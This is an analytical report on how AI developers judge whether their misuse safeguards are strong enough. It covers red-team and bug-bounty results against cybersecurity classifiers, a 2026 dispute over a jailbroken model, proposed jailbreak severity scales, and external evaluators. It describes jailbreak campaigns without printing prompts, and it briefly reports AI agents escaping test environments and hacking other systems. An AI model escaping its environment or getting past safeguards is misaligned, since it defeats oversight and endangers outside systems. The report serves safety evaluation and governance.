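Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument at each threshold that the risk is contained, covering increasingly capable attackers. For known weapons, the argument has to cover individuals and small teams. For new weapons, even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Once a model can automate AI research, the argument has to cover teams backed by leading states and the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. This is more specific than "sufficiently minimize" because it specifies which attackers the safeguards must stop, but Anthropic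 does not define how strong the argument has to be.

Anthropic's own plan is less demanding than its recommendations for the industry. It recommends a higher standard of protection against new weapons than against known ones, but its own plan promises only protections "at least as strong" as its current safeguards, extended to more uses of the model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

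Two of Anthropic's promises could be tested. The first is to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, which screened requests and answers. Testers could check this by attacking both systems with the same methods and budget. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic also plans to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Comparing the two groups would measure the red team's skill, and a failed attack is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled the testers are.

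None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet legal requirements, does cover them. Readers therefore have to look there to learn what Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards must achieve, even though Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as the statement of what it considers best practice.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must assess the risk that remains from each threat after mitigation and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

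### Google DeepMind's residual-risk assessment

Google DeepMind defines critical levels for models that could cause severe harm without mitigations. In April 2026, it added lower "tracked" levels for significant harm. It assesses residual risk at both levels and adds a safety case at the critical level, so it requires more evidence for more severe harms.

The assessment can take into account red-teaming results, the size of the release, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and how likely someone is to get around the mitigations. Google DeepMind then releases the model only if "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. For misuse, this applies to external release but not to internal use, where Google DeepMind considers its usual controls on employees sufficient.

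Frontier Risk's review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update's tracked levels but calls its new governance section thin. It also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### The case against "sufficiently minimize"

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that minimising risk sufficiently "sounds necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". If the same phrase fits a model that can help novices and one that can replace experts, engineers can't use it to determine how much better the second model's safeguards have to be.

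OpenAI argues that its 2025 framework strengthened the requirements for sufficient safeguards. The framework did improve the process, because OpenAI must now match safeguards to threats and report how well they work. But an outsider still can't predict from the framework whether a given test result would lead OpenAI to release a model or hold it back.

The problem extends across the industry. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54% overall.

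Under Stelling and colleagues' criteria, companies should define risk and mitigation thresholds in pairs: a measurable sign that a risk has increased, and a measurable level of protection that must then be in place. Companies should also explain why that protection would keep the risk within the limit they have set.

Companies scored lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the study that covers these thresholds. Ten of the twelve companies scored below 22%, and even a combination of their best practices would reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies also tended to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies may therefore be unable to show that their mitigations are strong enough for the risks.

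The scores measure what companies have written, not how safe their models are. A company could score well for defining a threshold that is far too lenient, or badly because its strict rules are unpublished. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the model card it had committed to. The study assessed an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% does not apply to the current one. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

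#### Why developers prefer judgement

Developers mainly argue that nobody yet knows the right numbers. Anthropic now considers lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". Its early experience with fixed rules for capability tests supports this view. The first version of its policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the point at which they might become dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could not confidently predict this buffer with its methods, so it relied on rough estimates. The company also required new tests every three months, which led teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. A fixed failure rate for safeguards could cause similar problems if evaluators had no reliable way to measure it.

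Google DeepMind likewise expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It also wants mitigations to be proportionate to the risk, so that they do not unnecessarily obstruct innovation.

Published thresholds can become inconvenient for a company when its model exceeds them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. The final framework, published the following month, left the thresholds out. Other companies may have concluded that it is safer for them not to publish any.

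These arguments are good reasons not to write one failure rate into a policy that has to last for years, but much weaker reasons not to choose a criterion before each test, when the developer already knows the model, the safeguards and the threat. OpenAI's framework provides for this through its efficacy thresholds. If OpenAI published these thresholds in its system cards, with the date it set them, outsiders could see whether the current model had met them, and OpenAI could still use its judgement and change them for the next model.

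### What the EU and California can enforce

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, and signatories must submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office.

The code comes closer than any of the company frameworks to requiring a pass criterion. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises it as requiring companies to set "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk for each risk they have identified. Companies must also explain how these thresholds guide their decisions. They must then decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether the risks are acceptable, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes. The code also requires a safety margin for errors in companies' assessments and for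 the possibility that someone will get around their mitigations.

However, companies can satisfy much of this by describing what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of the framework the company prepared under the code, ranks the model's abilities in tiers but has no corresponding scale for safeguards. The full framework may contain numbers that the summary leaves out, in which case EU officials could check them but the public could not.

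The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

The first cases may come soon. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission may have little power over mitigations that fail before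 release, even when the failure harms outsiders.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, argues that it prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition increases.

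A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state could probably act if a company skipped an assessment it had promised. Proving that a company had failed to minimise a risk "sufficiently" would be much harder if the company had never defined the word. The law could therefore discourage companies from publishing exact criteria, because precise commitments are easier to violate.

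The fines probably apply to the frameworks that companies publish to comply with the law, not to their voluntary policies. No outsider can directly force OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework or Anthropic to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 also does not require the state to approve a model before release. The US federal government intervened in the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5's safeguards through an export-control order.

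### Can a developer grade its own test?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to accept a residual risk and release a model. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

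At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Such an officer is unusual in the industry. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

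The people who make these decisions have reason to be lenient. If a release is delayed, the company immediately loses sales and ground to competitors. The harm from a false pass may come later, or never, and would fall largely on other people. Even a conscientious executive might interpret an ambiguous test result favourably under such pressure.

Employees may notice if a company's published account leaves out bad test results. At OpenAI, they can ask for a summary of the results and the advisory group's recommendations. Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff anonymously report suspected violations of its policy. This provides some protection, but employees also depend on the company for their income.

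Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment is not ideal. Its policy says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed measures for a federal system, which could include testing for catastrophic risks and licensing evaluators. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Congress had not passed any of the major proposals to regulate advanced AI by December 4.

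#### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Competition can affect the criterion as well as the people who apply it. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

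A reasonable argument for this clause is that if attackers can get the same help from another model, OpenAI's strict safeguards inconvenience legitimate users without preventing much harm. But the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival could be very weak. If OpenAI's safeguards took attackers 600 hours to get past and the rival's took 50, OpenAI could reduce its own to 60 hours and still meet that condition. The main limit is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

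Google DeepMind treats weaker safeguards at other companies as an ordinary part of its residual-risk assessment. It does not promise to announce when they have affected a decision, or to remain more protective than those companies.

If an argument about other companies' models plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, and the company must publish an analysis of its competitors and of how the comparison affected its assessment. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

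### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access. Anthropic had already promised to commission an external review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The trust can request other reviews. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information.

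On October 15, Anthropic went further by giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that develops tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

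These arrangements could solve some of the problems described earlier. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days to test Astra. An embedded assessor could have more time, follow a model through training and see tests that the company decided not to publish. The assessor could also check whether the company wrote down its pass criterion before seeing the results.

METR can criticise a release at Anthropic but can't stop it, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices. METR also has access only because Anthropic agreed to it. At OpenAI, the agreed scope could leave out the safeguard that most needs scrutiny.

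A company has good reason to redact instructions for a working jailbreak from a public report. But if it also redacts the number of hours the jailbreak took to find, readers can no longer judge the safeguard. Delay can matter just as much, because a critical report published a month after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it. Assessors could help readers by stating how much the company removed and whether any of the removed material affected their conclusions. Anthropic already asks the external reviewers of its Risk Reports to do something similar.

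Apollo Research has proposed that evaluators test the safety claims a developer makes. This would give an assessor a more definite task than judging whether a model is safe. For example, an assessor could test Anthropic's claim that its classifiers are at least as robust as the original ones by comparing them directly. A claim that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk would first have to be defined precisely enough for a test to show it was false. If Apollo tested such claims as one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, OpenAI could still redact confidential details and ask Apollo to delay its report.

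## The dispute over Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later because of a government order. US officials believed researchers had broken the model's cybersecurity safeguards, while Anthropic considered the break too minor to matter. The two sides had not agreed beforehand what kind of jailbreak would count as a failure, so they could not use the test results to settle the argument.

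### What Anthropic tested before the release

The system card for Fable 5 sets no pass criterion for the cybersecurity safeguards. The closest thing to one is Anthropic's prediction that the classifiers would withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all hacking tasks at once, whereas a task-specific jailbreak unblocks only one.

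When nobody tried to evade the safeguards, they flagged 407 of 410 runs of a benchmark in which the model builds attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, although the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to trigger.

For the red-teaming, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed one, the cause was probably the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. In the bug bounties, a jailbreak counted only if the model did all the key intellectual work itself.

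| Tester | Product attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
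| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack to the launch version, and about five days looking for a universal jailbreak | One working attack on Firefox and jailbreaks for several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreaks |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not specified | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed tasks |
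| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions that sometimes worked for several steps of longer tasks |

Most of the recorded human effort went into attacking a substitute for Fable 5. In the launch announcement, Anthropic cites more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing but doesn't mention that the public participants were attacking Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated those hours from the number of attempts. At 100 attempts an hour, each took an average of 36 seconds, so many were probably quick tries. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, although a paying customer could do both.

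The unnamed partner tested single questions with jailbreaks that were already public, and none of them worked. But UK AISI's testers developed a new jailbreak for these safeguards and had it working on single questions within hours.

### Whether UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak

AISI's jailbreak at first worked only on single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit software flaws. After about two more days of work, AISI extended it to tasks in which the model uses tools over many turns, and the model sometimes completed several malicious steps. AISI couldn't reliably get the model to complete long tasks, but it was still improving the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5. AISI described these results as interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by the hours it had spent on the attack, because much of that time had gone into adapting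 its methods to long tasks.

Three days after the release, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Whether AISI's finding contradicts this depends on the definition of "universal jailbreak". Anthropic had defined it, in a footnote to the launch announcement, as a jailbreak that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". AISI's jailbreak did not meet that definition, because the safeguards still stopped the model from reliably completing long tasks.

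The launch announcement had also limited the claim to long tasks and acknowledged that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. The June 12 statement left out both qualifications and described a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. If answers to single questions count as capabilities, AISI may have had such a method within hours, but outsiders can't tell because its published findings do not report what share of questions the jailbreak worked on. Anthropic corrected other parts of the system card on June 25 but did not update the section on AISI's results.

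The statement was therefore accurate about complete hacking tasks, but it made the evidence sound stronger than it was. It is also unclear whether the safeguards met Anthropic's prediction. They withstood attacks on single questions for only a few hours. On long tasks they held throughout AISI's testing, but that testing was shorter than the "several days" Anthropic had predicted.

### From the Amazon report to the suspension

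Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon reported that they had got past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government gave a much more alarming account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

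Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call gave no details and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

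Lutnick wrote that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used in this way. Export-control experts questioned whether the law applied, because customers use the models remotely and nothing is exported in the usual sense.

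Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave other models the problems from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model.

On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

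### Was the order justified?

Officials had some good reasons to act quickly. The report came from a company that runs much of the world's cloud computing, and the administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If the report was right, attackers could have used the model within days. A suspension was also reversible, unlike many successful attacks on banks or power grids. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

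The administration also blamed Anthropic's response. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything and say its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Anthropic objected mainly to the government's standard. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over one such jailbreak would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July, an under secretary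 at the Commerce Department told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic lists the government among the pre-release red-teamers, and a person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that officials had approved the launch. If that is true, the government accepted the safeguards and then rejected them within days, without having published what they had to achieve.

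Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the best public evidence about how serious the jailbreak was. It makes the examples in Amazon's report look harmless, since an attacker could have got the same results without Fable 5. But it doesn't rule out more harmful uses of the technique. Testers could have checked for these by trying the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, but Anthropic does not report such a test. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from those tests.

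The government has published no evidence that anyone reached the model's full hacking abilities. Based on the public evidence, the order looks disproportionate in hindsight, although officials had to decide before the comparison with other models was available. They also seem to have used a different criterion from Anthropic's. Fable 5 met the criterion that nobody had a universal jailbreak for long tasks, but not the criterion that no credible partner had reported any bypass.

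In the agreement that ended the dispute, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its safeguards as well as to its most advanced models. Early access could help the two sides agree on a criterion before a release, if they use the time to write one down.

### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how much more often, or how many trials the 99% figure is based on.

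The 99% figure was measured on a fixed set of known attacks, so it is a poor guide to how well the safeguards would resist new ones. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the change prevented very little harm, while users lost some help with legitimate requests.

The safeguards covered such low-risk behaviour in the first place because Anthropic had added a safety margin. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

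- **Prohibited:** work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that professionals do with permission and criminals do without it, such as developing exploits. Fable 5's classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large share as a precaution.
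- **Benign:** ordinary work such as debugging. The classifiers should allow it, but sometimes block it by mistake.

The safety margin consists of the low-risk and benign requests that the classifiers block. Suppose, for illustration, that a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, the classifiers catch 900 of the harmful requests and block 2,000 harmless ones. With a wider margin, they catch 990 and block 20,000. The wider margin cuts the number of missed harmful requests from 100 to ten, but the classifiers block 200 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one they catch. On most interfaces, each false positive does fairly little harm, because Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request.

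A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get only probably harmless requests past the classifier, so evaluators who count every bypass as a failure will overestimate the danger. They need to record which category of request got through.

On June 30, Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were of this minor kind. That is hard to reconcile with its system card, because AISI's jailbreak produced answers about exploiting software flaws, and exploit development is in the high-risk category. AISI's answers may have been too basic to matter, but neither organisation has published enough detail to show this.

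Anthropic appears to have narrowed the margin somewhat for Fable 5.1 in September, judging by the test on real defensive sessions described earlier. The margin is still wide, and wider than the one for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model that could do less harm.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

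Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
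| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the last two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a problem in practice. The same jailbreak can rate very differently on the two pairs. For example, a jailbreak that anyone can copy might produce only textbook information.

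The sum of the four scores determines the initial level. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy to find it is. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the initial level but never lower it. They might raise it if a single output is exceptionally dangerous, no fix will be available soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

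The scale needs its rule about zero because it adds scores. Anthropic describes the levels as logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. Expected harm, N × q × H, is zero if any factor is zero, but a sum of scores can still be high when one of them is zero. Without the rule, a public and easily copied jailbreak could get a high rating for unlocking something that every search engine provides.

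#### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that a huge number of programs use. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find this flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very high. If the technique worked on nothing else, its breadth score would be zero, which would reduce the total. But reviewers could still raise the final level to critical, because Anthropic lists a new and serious flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

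If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets exactly the same output, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and attackers now have other ways to do the same thing. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

A rating is therefore valid only for a particular date and the tools available then. It can fall even if the safeguard has not improved, for example when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. This brings back the problem, described earlier, of companies using one another's models to justify lower standards.

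The Amazon jailbreak would probably get CJS-0 under this rule if the examples in the report are representative of what the technique can do. The rule makes sense if the aim is to measure additional harm, though it is reasonable to be suspicious because Anthropic proposed it after making the same argument in its own defence. However, the rule ignores the other three axes. If six companies did find the workaround within days, it was very easy to discover, and a government might reasonably want to know that even if the first results were harmless.

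### The alternative axes from CNAS

In an analysis published while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed four other axes:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field such as hacking, or across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out with tools.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content is, taking into account whether people could already get it elsewhere.
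- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Universality resembles breadth on the CJS scale, and unlocks resembles capability gain. Diffusion combines discoverability with part of ease of weaponization. Depth has no direct equivalent on the CJS scale, although the argument about AISI's finding depends on it. AISI's jailbreak reached several subjects within hours but could not reliably complete a long task. With separate scores for universality and depth, Anthropic could have reported both facts without deciding whether the jailbreak was "universal".

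The CJS scale is more practical because it has scoring rules and produces a single level, whereas CNAS does not explain how to combine its four judgements. CNAS is more specific about who should make these judgements. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, rate it and choose a proportionate response, from a patch to identity checks or a complete shutdown. If such a process had existed in June, officials could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before deciding on an export-control order.

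### What a severity scale adds to a pass criterion

"No jailbreak found" is a poor pass criterion, because a product can meet it only if the testers do not look very hard. "No universal jailbreak found" is more realistic, but a product could meet it and still have a narrow jailbreak that reveals an unknown flaw in banking software. A severity scale lets a developer set a criterion between the two. For example, the developer could require that 1,000 hours of red-teaming by experienced attackers produce no jailbreaks rated CJS-3 or higher and at most two rated CJS-2.

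The scale provides only one part of that criterion, so the developer still has to decide how many hours to require, who the testers should be and what they may use.

A jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps secret scores zero on the CJS scale's discoverability axis. Nearly all jailbreaks found in pre-release tests are secret, so they get lower ratings than they would if someone posted them online after the launch. Lower ratings are sensible for deciding what to fix first, but too lenient for deciding whether to release a model. For a release decision, the developer should score each jailbreak as if it were already public.

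Assessing capability gain requires the most judgement. Suppose a jailbroken Fable 5 finds a flaw in 45 of 50 runs, and a weaker model finds the same flaw in one of 50 without a jailbreak. An attacker searching thousands of programs would get far more from Fable 5, but a reviewer might score the gain as zero because both models can find the flaw. Reviewers therefore need to agree on how often, and at what cost, the weaker model must succeed for its results to count as equivalent.

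A developer can still be lenient despite the ban on lowering a rating, because the ban applies only after someone has scored the four axes. Scoring the capability gain as zero instead of one is enough to end the process at CJS-0. Developers currently have a lot of control over such decisions. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and set their own timetables for fixes. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these companies. Anthropic has promised to start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but only once someone has confirmed the severity.

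Software security has had similar scales for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in three of them: CVSS, which rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC, which helps organisations decide how to respond. The CJS scale combines parts of CVSS and EPSS in one number and leaves most decisions about how to respond to developers and governments.

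Others have continued this work. In July, FAR.AI launched a public ranking that estimates how much an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each model reliably, instead of using severity levels. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it tested four leading models under identical conditions. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared scale would make it harder for a developer to choose a definition of "serious" after seeing the results, if someone else can check the scores.
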